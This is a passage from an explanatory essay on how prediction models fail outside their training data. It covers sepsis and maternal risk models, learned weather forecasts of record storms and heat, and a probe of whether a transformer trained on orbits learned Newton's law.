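The method of counting matters even more for a score that changes all day. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the version without local training on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. They first gave each stay a single score, as most studies do, using the highest in the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86. They then tested, for every hour of each stay, whether a recent high score predicted that sepsis would begin within the next eight hours. The average AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one. Some hospitals silence further alerts for a period after each one to spare their staff, so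 an early false alert could suppress a later correct one. When the researchers simulated this with an eight-hour period, the AUC fell to 0.53.

Wong, Currey and colleagues had found AUCs between 0.81 and 0.85 for individual scores over the next 12 hours in three of their systems, and 0.75 in Michigan. The lack of local training and the hour-by-hour calculation may each explain part of the difference, but neither study separates their effects.

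### A maternal risk model in Nigeria

Most of this evidence comes from large American hospitals with detailed electronic records. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a smaller study, published in the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies*, of a model that estimates health risks for pregnant women. The model uses simple measurements such as age, blood pressure, heart rate, blood glucose and temperature. A logistic regression weights the predictions of a random forest, gradient boosting and a support vector machine. The researchers trained the model on Asian benchmark data and tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in south-western Nigeria.

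The AUC fell from 0.964 on the benchmark data to 0.865 in Nigeria. With the threshold set to classify 80 per cent of the lower-risk women correctly, the share of high-risk women that the model caught fell from 95.7 to 74.5 per cent. The average gap between predicted and actual risk, or calibration error, rose from 0.045 to 0.234. The model still ranked women usefully overall, but it did much worse for the third with the highest blood glucose, where its AUC was 0.581 and it flagged two-thirds of the women who were not at high risk. The group was small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for its AUC runs from 0.430 to 0.732, so the model may have done no better than chance in this group.

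Models trained on one public collection kept an AUC of 0.920 in Nigeria, while those trained on another fell to 0.816. Plain logistic regression held up better than the complex combination. This suggests that a stronger restriction bias can help when the benchmark poorly predicts performance in the clinic, although Epic's model improved after the opposite change, from logistic regression to trees. The reported figures are not enough to tell whether the Nigerian patients differed, whether the same measurements implied a different risk, or whether the hospitals assigned risk levels by different standards.

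### Testing and monitoring at the hospital

A hospital can run a model silently before using it, storing the scores without showing them to staff. Mass General Brigham did this and learned how many false alarms to expect at each threshold. The four systems in the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues show why such a test is useful. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to flag 60 per cent of its cases, so the model would have flagged fewer at Emory's threshold of 37. But the results of a local test do not last. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that every model has an implicit expiry date, since patients, treatments and record-keeping all change.

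Drift monitoring means regularly checking a model's inputs, outputs or accuracy for such changes. The number of alerts is available immediately and would have revealed the change in spring 2020 within two or three weeks. But it doesn't measure whether the alerts are correct, and it can't reveal a change that leaves the number the same. Accuracy is more informative, but calculating it requires patients' outcomes. Dutta and colleagues calculated it weekly and found no drift, though their study lasted less than six months.

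Some outcomes take much longer to observe than sepsis. For a model that predicts survival after 30 days, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests also checking how well it predicts survival after five days. A sudden fall in five-day performance would give an earlier warning. This check would miss a problem that affects only later deaths, such as a change in care after patients leave hospital.

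Successful alerts also distort the outcomes themselves. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, 40 of those 100 would develop sepsis without an alert, and prompt treatment prevents half of the cases. Only 20 flagged patients then develop sepsis, so the model seems to be right 20 per cent of the time instead of 40. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect and found that a model's measured accuracy can fall sharply when the model has not changed at all. A hospital might then abandon a tool because it works. They propose the correction

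true precision = observed precision − CE / P(A),

where precision is the share of flagged patients who would fall ill without the alert, P(A) is the share of patients flagged, and CE is the change that the model causes in the overall rate of illness. In the example, CE is −20/1,000 = −0.02 and P(A) is 0.1, so the formula gives 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, the correct figure.

Estimating CE is difficult because it requires knowing how well the treatment works and assuming that no unrecorded factor affects both treatment and outcome. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, so it does not yet suit a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes. Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients would give a cleaner estimate, but could put those patients at risk once staff depend on the alerts.

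A sepsis alert can also help make its own prediction come true, because it may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 label. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They consider a large effect unlikely, because the rate of sepsis did not change when the new version arrived and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

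### Recalibration, retraining and regulation

Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities without changing how it ranks patients. One method, Platt scaling, converts each score s into

1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b)))

and chooses a and b to match observed outcomes. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) shows how well this can work. The model looks for weak pumping of the heart in recordings of its electrical activity. In 4,092 external cases, it predicted an average risk of 28.4 per cent, while only 8.7 per cent had the condition. After Platt scaling, the average prediction was 8.6 per cent. However, the excess came from the training method, which had deliberately over-represented patients with the condition, so the researchers could correct it with data from the original sites. When the patients themselves have changed, a hospital needs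 recent outcomes to find the right a and b. And because the ranking stays the same as long as a is positive, recalibration could not have rescued the first Epic model, whose early scores barely separated patients with sepsis from the rest.

Retraining can also change the ranking. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care records from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more sepsis case and wrongly flag seven more of the other 89 patients than it would have in 2008 to 2010. Unlabelled records are available without delay, but a model trained on 1,500 of them from the new period plus the data from 2008 to 2016 missed about as many sepsis cases as one trained in the ordinary way on the 2008 to 2016 data alone.

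The benefit of local retraining for Epic's second version is also uncertain. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not measure it because all their hospitals had adapted the model. The unadapted version at Tuttle and colleagues' hospitals reached a similar AUC per stay. Retraining on records from after deployment is also risky. If alerts lead doctors to prevent sepsis in patients with certain warning signs, those signs will look harmless in the new data. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends models that estimate a patient's outcome under a stated treatment. These models avoid this problem, but they again depend on adjusting correctly for why doctors treat some patients and not others.

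Changing a model may also require a regulator's approval. In the United States, a 2022 law lets the maker of a medical device agree on a predetermined change control plan with the Food and Drug Administration. The plan describes the changes the maker intends and how it will test them, and changes within the plan then need no new application. This suits routine retraining better than an emergency, since nobody in 2019 could have planned an update for COVID-19. Wong, Cao and colleagues therefore want hospitals to be able to assess alerts quickly and switch them off themselves, as Michigan did.

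## Weather forecasts of storms stronger than any in the training data

Unlike a hospital whose patients have changed, forecasters can't collect new records and retrain their model for a storm stronger than any on record, because no examples of one exist yet. The same physical laws govern such a storm, so the change is a covariate shift. The model has to extrapolate beyond the strongest storm in its training data, as the learners with two seconds of data about the toy car had to extrapolate beyond theirs.

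### Learned and physics-based forecasts

A forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes its analyses by combining observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short earlier forecast (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). A physics-based model then solves the equations of motion for the air, step by step, on a grid. It uses approximate formulas for processes smaller than a grid cell, such as the rising air in a thundercloud.

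A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write one step of such a model as

x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t)),

where x(t) is the state of the whole atmosphere at time t, NN is the network and Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. The output becomes the next input, so a ten-day forecast in six-hour steps takes 40 steps. The training data are about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. Most learned models use ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5. The network contains no laws of physics except what it picks up from these data, but it can run 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast as a physics-based model.

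Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute much of the accuracy of learned models to training data that leave out fast, small-scale motion. In a physics-based model, small errors in this motion grow quickly and spoil forecasts of larger patterns. A network trained on coarse data learns how small motions usually affect large ones, without that rapid growth of errors. The length of the forecast step is therefore part of the inductive bias. Among the published versions of one learned model, Pangu-Weather, forecasts in 24-hour steps stayed useful for 9.3 days and those in one-hour steps for 2.0 days. This fits the explanation, although shorter steps also give errors more chances to accumulate.

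Several learned models are now in daily use. In 2025, ECMWF began running an ensemble version of its AIFS model operationally. (An ensemble is a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting states or in random choices along the way.) *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the US National Hurricane Center began using a Google DeepMind model in its official forecasts the same year. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) found that, by early September 2026, the model's track forecasts for the season had been more accurate than the Center's own. In October 2026, the model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first pointed towards Louisiana. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says the model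 gives up to an extra day of warning and announces its release as open source.

### Removing the strong storms from the training data

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a learned model can extrapolate from weaker storms to stronger ones. A grey swan is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example of it. The researchers turned strong storms into grey swans by deleting them from the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, and trained the model FourCastNet on the rest. They measured a storm's strength by its lowest sea-level air pressure in hectopascals (hPa), where a lower pressure means a stronger storm.

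They made five training sets and trained five networks on each, with different random starting weights, for a total of 25.

| Training set | Samples left out | Forecasts of the strongest storms |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | none | fairly good, somewhat too weak |
| Random cut | a quarter of all samples, none with a strong tropical storm | about the same |
| No strong storms | all with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, also a quarter | far too weak |
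| None in the Western Pacific | those with such a pressure in the tropical Western Pacific | partly successful there |
| None in the North Atlantic | those with such a pressure in the tropical North Atlantic | partly successful there |

The limit of 988 hPa removes roughly Categories 3 to 5 on the hurricane scale. The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5, for at least 12 hours. Each network made 51 forecasts of each storm from slightly different starting states.

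The networks trained without strong storms failed in two ways. When a forecast began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, they predicted the first day of strengthening with some skill, but the predicted strengthening then slowed sharply, and the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

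The difference was large for Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 140 kilometres per hour within a day. Almost all the forecasts by networks trained on the complete data or the random cut reached the Category 5 threshold, though about a day late. Every forecast by the networks trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first, and its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days.

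These failures did not show up in the usual scores. Networks trained with and without strong storms were about equally accurate on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 storms, and they predicted the tracks of the strongest storms about equally well. The test in which data was removed at random also rules out the smaller training set as the cause of the failures.

The training data without strong tropical storms still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, because winter storms outside the tropics often reach them, but these examples did not help. Heat from condensing water vapour drives a tropical cyclone, and its strongest winds blow near the centre. Storms at higher latitudes get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, and their low pressure can occur with fairly light winds. Training data can therefore include a value of one variable but not its combination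 with the values of all the others.

Training on strong tropical storms from another ocean did help. The networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms predicted that all the test storms there would intensify, and many of their pressure forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the complete data. The results for the North Atlantic were similar. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs indirectly reveal the location, so a network could have learned a separate rule for each ocean. The training data did not rule this out, but the networks at least partly applied what they had learned in one ocean to the other.

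The experiment covers one model and one kind of weather. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet because training newer models 25 times would have taken too much computing power. They expect other models that learn in the same way to have the same limit, but have not shown this.

### Record rain in Dubai

A storm over the United Arab Emirates on 16 April 2024 provided a natural test of whether learned models can apply what they learn from other regions. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, report 144 mm of rain at Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth, and a national record of 259.5 mm in 24 hours at another station. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, studied how three learned models forecast the storm. Averaged over a 100 by 100 km square around Dubai,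 rainfall in ERA5 peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm there in the training data.

The learned models GraphCast and AIFS predicted rainfall peaks of more than 50 mm five days ahead, at nearly the right time and place. GraphCast predicted over 40 mm eight days ahead. A third model, FuXi, got the timing and the circulation right, but its five-day forecast stayed below 33 mm.

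The Dubai study argues that GraphCast and AIFS learned from similar storms of equal or greater strength in other places, which it calls translocation, rather than extrapolating from lighter rain. The wind and humidity near Dubai were each within their previous local range, but together they carried far more moisture north than any earlier storm there. The training data included many storms of the same type, with at least as much rain, elsewhere between 20 and 50 degrees north.

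The researchers traced which parts of the input affected the rain predicted at Dubai, to check whether the networks could use distant information. In both models, even a single six-hour step depended on conditions from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. This shows only that the models could have learned from distant storms, so the researchers also fine-tuned a model on altered data, and the results again pointed to translocation. They found no evidence of extrapolation. Training GraphCast from scratch without the similar storms would have been a direct test, but it was too expensive. FuXi's failure shows that suitable examples elsewhere don't guarantee a good forecast.

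### Records of heat, cold and wind

Single storms can't show how often learned models miss a record. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, therefore collected all the local records in a year. For each grid cell s and calendar month m, the old heat record is

r(s, m) = the highest temperature in cell s during month m in ERA5, 1979 to 2017,

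and any later temperature above r(s, m) counts as a new one. They did not raise r after a new record, because the models did not learn from it either. Over land outside Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records by this definition. One heatwave can set thousands of them, so there were far fewer independent events.

The researchers compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over the whole year, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), and all three learned models predicted wind more accurately. But HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was greatest in forecasts for the next few days.

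The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, while HRES's errors grew much less. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the models' forecasts near the most extreme local value in the training data.

This comparison is subject to the forecaster's dilemma, in which scoring only the days that turned out extreme favours forecasters who predict extremes freely. Suppose temperatures vary around normal with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and a forecast varies just as much and has a correlation of 0.95 with the outcome. If both follow normal distributions, the forecast's root-mean-square error is 1.26 degrees. Shrinking every forecast 5 per cent towards normal lowers this to 1.25. But on days 12 degrees above normal, the same change raises the error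 from 1.39 to 1.67 degrees and the average shortfall from 0.6 to 1.17. The shortfall also grows linearly with the temperature. A cautious forecast can therefore reproduce both the reversal and the steady growth of errors without any cap.

Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by selecting cases in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. The shrunken forecast in the example would do better on such a test, because it is right on average for any temperature it predicts. HRES still did better in the real test, so shrinkage is probably not the whole explanation. But the test covered far fewer cases, and it measured errors against ECMWF's own analysis, which comes from the same system as HRES.

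Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object to comparing single forecasts. Training on squared error makes a network predict the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES calculates one of them. If there is a 10 per cent chance of 42 degrees and a 90 per cent chance of 36, the best forecast by squared error is 36.6 degrees, which gives no indication of the dangerous heat that might occur. An ensemble can include both possibilities. They therefore compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two learned ones, GenCast and FGN, on heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't).

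| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every member | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, physics-based | 39–45% | – |
| ECMWF, with statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 21% |
| FGN | 9–17% | 24% |

On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than any member of the physics-based ensemble had forecast only 12 hours earlier. The learned ensembles had assigned a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

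The ranking depends on what counts as the true temperature. ERA5 had 622,799 record cases in 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The learned ensembles clearly won when scored against the operational analysis, on which their developers had fine-tuned them, but the results against ERA5 were mixed. They won again, by a smaller margin, when scored against measurements at 5,778 weather stations, but even they completely missed about half of the station records.

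These findings are compatible with the failure of FourCastNet. A July record in London would be an ordinary temperature in many other places, so the training data contain examples of such heat. The networks trained without strong tropical storms anywhere had no comparable examples. Wessel and colleagues accept that learned models may still have trouble extrapolating. Their results cover one variable in one year and leave open whether the same would hold for cyclones and extreme rain.

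### Better tracks and weaker winds

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared learned and physics-based ensembles on tropical cyclones. They turned the positions each ensemble predicted for a storm into a probability map, then measured how much probability lay where the storm actually went. Of 41 storms in 2025, the learned ensemble FGN did better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on about 90 per cent, and GenCast, another learned ensemble, did better on 78 per cent. The study excluded twelve other storms because too few members of at least one ensemble contained a recognisable cyclone. It also tested only storms that occurred, so the result doesn't show how often each system predicts a cyclone that never forms.

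FGN also placed the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure more accurately. But for roughly the first week of the forecast, both learned models underestimated the peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of ECMWF's analysis on average.

The two results are consistent because a storm's path and its strength depend on different things. Sun and colleagues point out in the FourCastNet study that large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and that these winds are not rare even when the storm is. The training data therefore contain plenty of examples relevant to the track of an unprecedented storm. The peak wind depends on conditions in a small area near the centre, and the training data contain few examples of those conditions.

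This pattern extends beyond one year. Messori, Lau and colleagues reviewed 73 studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026). They found that learned models are usually better at forecasting cyclone tracks and temperature extremes, while physics-based models are usually better at forecasting the intensity of the most severe events. They note that most tests on record-breaking weather used single forecasts, and that promising results for learned ensembles often came from the models' own developers. Their search left out preprints, so the review does not cover Wessel and colleagues' study.

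### Why the forecasts are too weak

The researchers offer several explanations, and the experiments separate some of them.

The best-supported explanation for the failure is the lack of strong storms in the training data. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from FourCastNet's training data and changed nothing else, its forecasts of such storms failed. Networks with the same architecture and training objective did fairly well when the same amount of data was removed at random.

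The training objective can also make predicted storms too weak, even when the training data contain strong ones. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of models from weather services around the world, describes how squared error encourages smoothing. A forecast that puts a strong storm slightly in the wrong place is penalized twice, once where it predicted the storm and once where the storm was. A blurred, weaker storm receives a smaller penalty. Squared error can't be the only cause, because FGN and GenCast use objectives designed to represent the whole range of outcomes and still predict weak peak winds.

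Spectral bias, the tendency to learn slow variation first, adds to the smoothing because a cyclone's core is small and has steep changes in wind and pressure. The Dubai study found that learned models also make poor predictions of some rain that is within the tail of the global training data. It attributes this partly to spectral bias and partly to the small number of examples. Training on more storms of the same kind might ease the shortage of examples without removing the spectral bias.

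Predicted storms are too weak partly because ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, so even a model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would underestimate them. Developers fine-tuned FGN and GenCast on ECMWF's more detailed operational analyses, but Chalumeau and colleagues found that the predicted storms remained closer in strength to those in ERA5 than to those in the analyses. They suggest that pretraining still influences the models, but they did not test this. Weak storms in ERA5 can't explain FourCastNet's failure, however, because Sun and colleagues used ERA5 both to train the networks and to evaluate them.

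Missing physical constraints are a less convincing cause. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds that circle a tropical cyclone nearly satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where V is the wind speed, r the distance from the centre, Z the height at which the air has a given pressure, g gravity and f a term for the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure difference, and the right side is the outward effect of the curved path and the rotation. FourCastNet's storms broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre. But they broke it about equally with and without strong storms in the training data, although only one set of networks forecast the Category 5 storms well. Chalumeau and colleagues likewise found that wind and pressure vary together almost as they should in FGN and GenCast, even though both are too weak. A model can keep a physical relation and miss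 the extreme, or break the relation and predict the extreme fairly well.

Physics-based models are still less tied to the range of past weather, because their equations apply to any pressure or temperature. A learned model's bias towards typical behaviour is sometimes useful. Messori and colleagues describe a cold front over the US High Plains in December 2022 that lowered temperatures by more than 34 degrees within 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, learned models predicted the front's arrival better than physics-based models, which moved it too slowly, but the learned models did not reproduce the abrupt change in temperature. The original study speculates that they had learned the usual speed of such fronts, which happened to be right this time.

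### Simulated extremes and hybrid models

Developers often handle rare events by giving them more weight in training or repeating them. This can't help with events that are missing from the data, so Sun and colleagues discuss adding artificial ones. They prefer storms from physics-based models to those from a generative network, because nobody had shown that such networks produce realistic extremes beyond their own training data.

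Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, demonstrate one way to simulate extreme storms. They start from a real storm and use gradient descent to adjust the starting state of the atmosphere, rather than a network's weights, and find a small change that leads to a chosen outcome. The real Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. With slightly altered starting conditions, their simulated Fiona instead followed a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They obtained similar storms from four other hurricanes.

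Whether training on simulated storms improves forecasts of real ones is still largely unknown. In the FourCastNet experiment, strong storms in the training data helped, but those were real storms from ERA5. Simulated storms would also pass on the errors of the model that made them, and a developer has to fit each one into a realistic state of the rest of the atmosphere. Messori and colleagues list training on simulations of warmer climates and adding physical constraints among the remedies that remain largely untested.

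More evidence supports hybrid models. In spectral nudging, a physics-based model calculates the forecast while a correction keeps pulling its large-scale patterns towards those of a learned model. The learned model thus guides the patterns that steer storms, and the physics-based model produces the fine detail. According to Messori and colleagues, a Chinese system that used this method to combine FuXi with a physics-based model kept FuXi's skill at forecasting cyclone tracks and the physics-based model's skill at forecasting cyclone intensity and heavy rain. In another study, a regional physics-based model took the conditions at its borders from Pangu-Weather. For the North China floods of July 2023, it gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain 8.5 days ahead, compared with three days when the border conditions came from a physics-based global model.

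Statistical correction of a physics-based forecast is a simpler kind of hybrid. In Wessel and colleagues' comparison, it reduced the share of heat records that were hotter than every ensemble member to about the level of the learned ensembles. But only about 72 records occurred for every 100 that the corrected ensemble predicted. A correction fitted to past forecasts also has to extrapolate when the weather falls outside their range.

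On current evidence, a hybrid of physics-based and learned models is the better choice for a weather service that needs both accurate storm tracks and realistic intensities. But the evidence is uneven. Many studies cover only one event or region and compare the hybrid only with its own physics-based model. The results also don't establish how hybrids perform on storms stronger than any in the learned model's training data.

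### Warnings in a warming climate

Climate change makes this weakness more serious, because weather records are now broken much more often than they would be in a stable climate. Retraining a model every year adds the latest records to its training data, but the next record will still be more extreme than anything in that data.

For public warnings, the worst error is a confident forecast of a moderate storm when a strong one is coming. All the networks trained without strong storms made this error with Hurricane Lee, so the agreement between their forecasts would have falsely reassured a forecaster. People who expect a Category 3 storm may stay in homes that a Category 5 storm will destroy. A good track forecast still helps the authorities know which coast to prepare, but they may plan for too little wind.

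How much a missed extreme matters also depends on the cost of protection. If protection costs C and prevents a loss L, it pays on average when the probability of the event exceeds C/L. Closing flood gates for $10,000 to prevent $1 million of damage is worthwhile when the probability of a flood is above 1 per cent. An evacuation that costs a quarter of the loss it prevents is worthwhile only when the probability is above 25 per cent. Messori and colleagues cite a study of temperature and wind extremes in which HRES missed fewer events, which made it more valuable where protection was cheap, while AIFS raised fewer false alarms, which made it more valuable where protection was expensive.

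Zhang and colleagues recommend that weather services keep running physics-based models alongside learned ones. Physics-based models can also miss extremes, and the physics-based ensemble entirely missed about two in five of the heat records of 2022. Running both still helps because their errors have partly different causes. If the two models predict similar tracks for a cyclone but very different strengths, forecasters have a reason to look more closely before telling people that the storm will be moderate.

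## Planetary orbits: accurate predictions without the law of gravity

A weather model can forecast well without anyone knowing how much physics it has learned. Planetary motion allows a stricter test, because physicists know the law behind it and can write it in one line. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses in the 17th century, and Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation that also covers cannonballs and pendulums. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network to predict orbits and then tested whether its inductive bias was towards Newton's mechanics. They designed a way to measure a network's bias, whereas most researchers in the earlier cases inferred it from the network's mistakes.

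### Ten million solar systems

The network is a transformer. It reads a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and represents each as a list of numbers. In every layer, a step called attention updates each list with a weighted mix of information from the earlier tokens. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token.

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each, and recorded each system as a sequence of 1,000 positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with one token per bin, which gave 20 billion tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on them. On solar systems outside the training set, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

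The network could have reached this accuracy with more than one rule. The simulation ignores the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit is an ellipse. A network that fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it makes the same predictions as one that calculates forces. Their outputs differ only on tasks other than predicting orbits.

### The inductive bias probe

A world model, in the paper's sense, is a set of states and a function φ that maps each input x to a state φ(x). For an orbit, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The probe has four steps.

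1. Make a small dataset in which the labels depend only on the state.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained network on it.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat this with many such datasets, and compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

The probe doesn't score accuracy, because several ways of extending a small dataset can be consistent with the same world model. When there are finitely many states and the labels are 0 or 1, Vafa and colleagues calculate two quantities:

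R-IB = the probability that m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′)

D-IB = the probability that m(x) ≠ m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′).

Here m is the rule the network has learned after fine-tuning, and the probabilities are averages over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB measures whether the network treats inputs in the same state alike, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes between different states.

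Suppose a strip has two squares, A and B. A counter starts on A, and each input is a list of its moves. The two fine-tuning examples are "stay", which ends on A, and "right, stay", which ends on B. Each square is randomly labeled 0 or 1, so there are four equally likely datasets. The table shows the predictions when A is labeled 0 and B is labeled 1, followed by the scores over all four datasets. For simplicity, the scores include the two training examples.

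| Learner | "stay" (A) | "right, left" (A) | "right" (B) | "right, stay" (B) | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by the square | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Goes by the number of moves | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Always answers 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first two learners both fit the training examples perfectly and differ only in their other predictions. The third shows why R-IB alone is not enough. Even the first learner has a D-IB of only 1/2, because half of the datasets give both squares the same label. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

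The states of an orbit vary continuously, so the comparison uses distances instead of exact matches. For two inputs, the researchers calculate

I(x, x′) = −(the average of (m(x) − m(x′))² over all the datasets),

which is close to zero when the network consistently gives both inputs similar answers. They calculate the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input. If the network extends small datasets as the oracle does, the two values should agree.

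### Forces that follow no law

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 100 datasets of 100 examples each, with labels that were linear functions of the orbit's state. The fine-tuned networks often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer on gravitational force itself. They gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the positions in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other positions were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to describe the predicted strength of the force. Newton's law says that

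F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program returned a different formula for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When a simple nearest-neighbour method received the true states, the same procedure found Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it had a separate law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network. The formulas may vary only because no short formula fits the network's predictions, so the program returns whichever poor approximation best fits each sample.

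A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so the training data contain little information about m₂, which might also make the test seem unfair. The researchers partly allowed for this by including the true force at two positions from every test orbit. Since the masses don't change along an orbit, the model then had to find only how the force depends on distance. They also trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. It did poorly on the probe as well, and symbolic regression gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

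Three language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) did badly on a similar task. For each of five solar systems, they received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the force at the rest. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. A model that guessed this could have solved the task by fitting one constant, because within a single system the force is a constant divided by r². Newton's law was certainly in the models' training text, so the result shows that they failed to recognise where it applied. The experiment was small and is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

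### Board positions and legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to a longer version of the strip of squares and to the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of discs. They trained five types of network to predict the next move. On a strip with five squares, every network's top prediction was always a legal move, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores were high on short strips and fell as the researchers added squares.

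In Othello, more than 99 per cent of the networks' top predictions were legal moves, but the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. Much of the confusion was between different boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the discs wrong but the set of legal moves right. Training on the next move teaches a network to predict which moves are legal, so it can treat two boards with the same legal moves as the same.

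The Othello results also give reason to doubt the probe. A transformer without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84, no worse than the pretrained one on the first measure and better on the second. Yet when the researchers trained both to identify which player had more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the other 75.4 per cent. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores do better on such new tasks, but they give the correlations without their signs. Calculated from their tables, the correlations between probe scores and accuracy on the three tasks they tried are about −0.5, −0.65 and −0.96, so higher scores went with worse results across the ten networks. One recurrent network without pretraining strongly affects these figures, but they stay negative without it. The researchers measured the failure to predict forces separately, so this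 doubt does not apply to that finding.

### Does fine-tuning damage what it measures?

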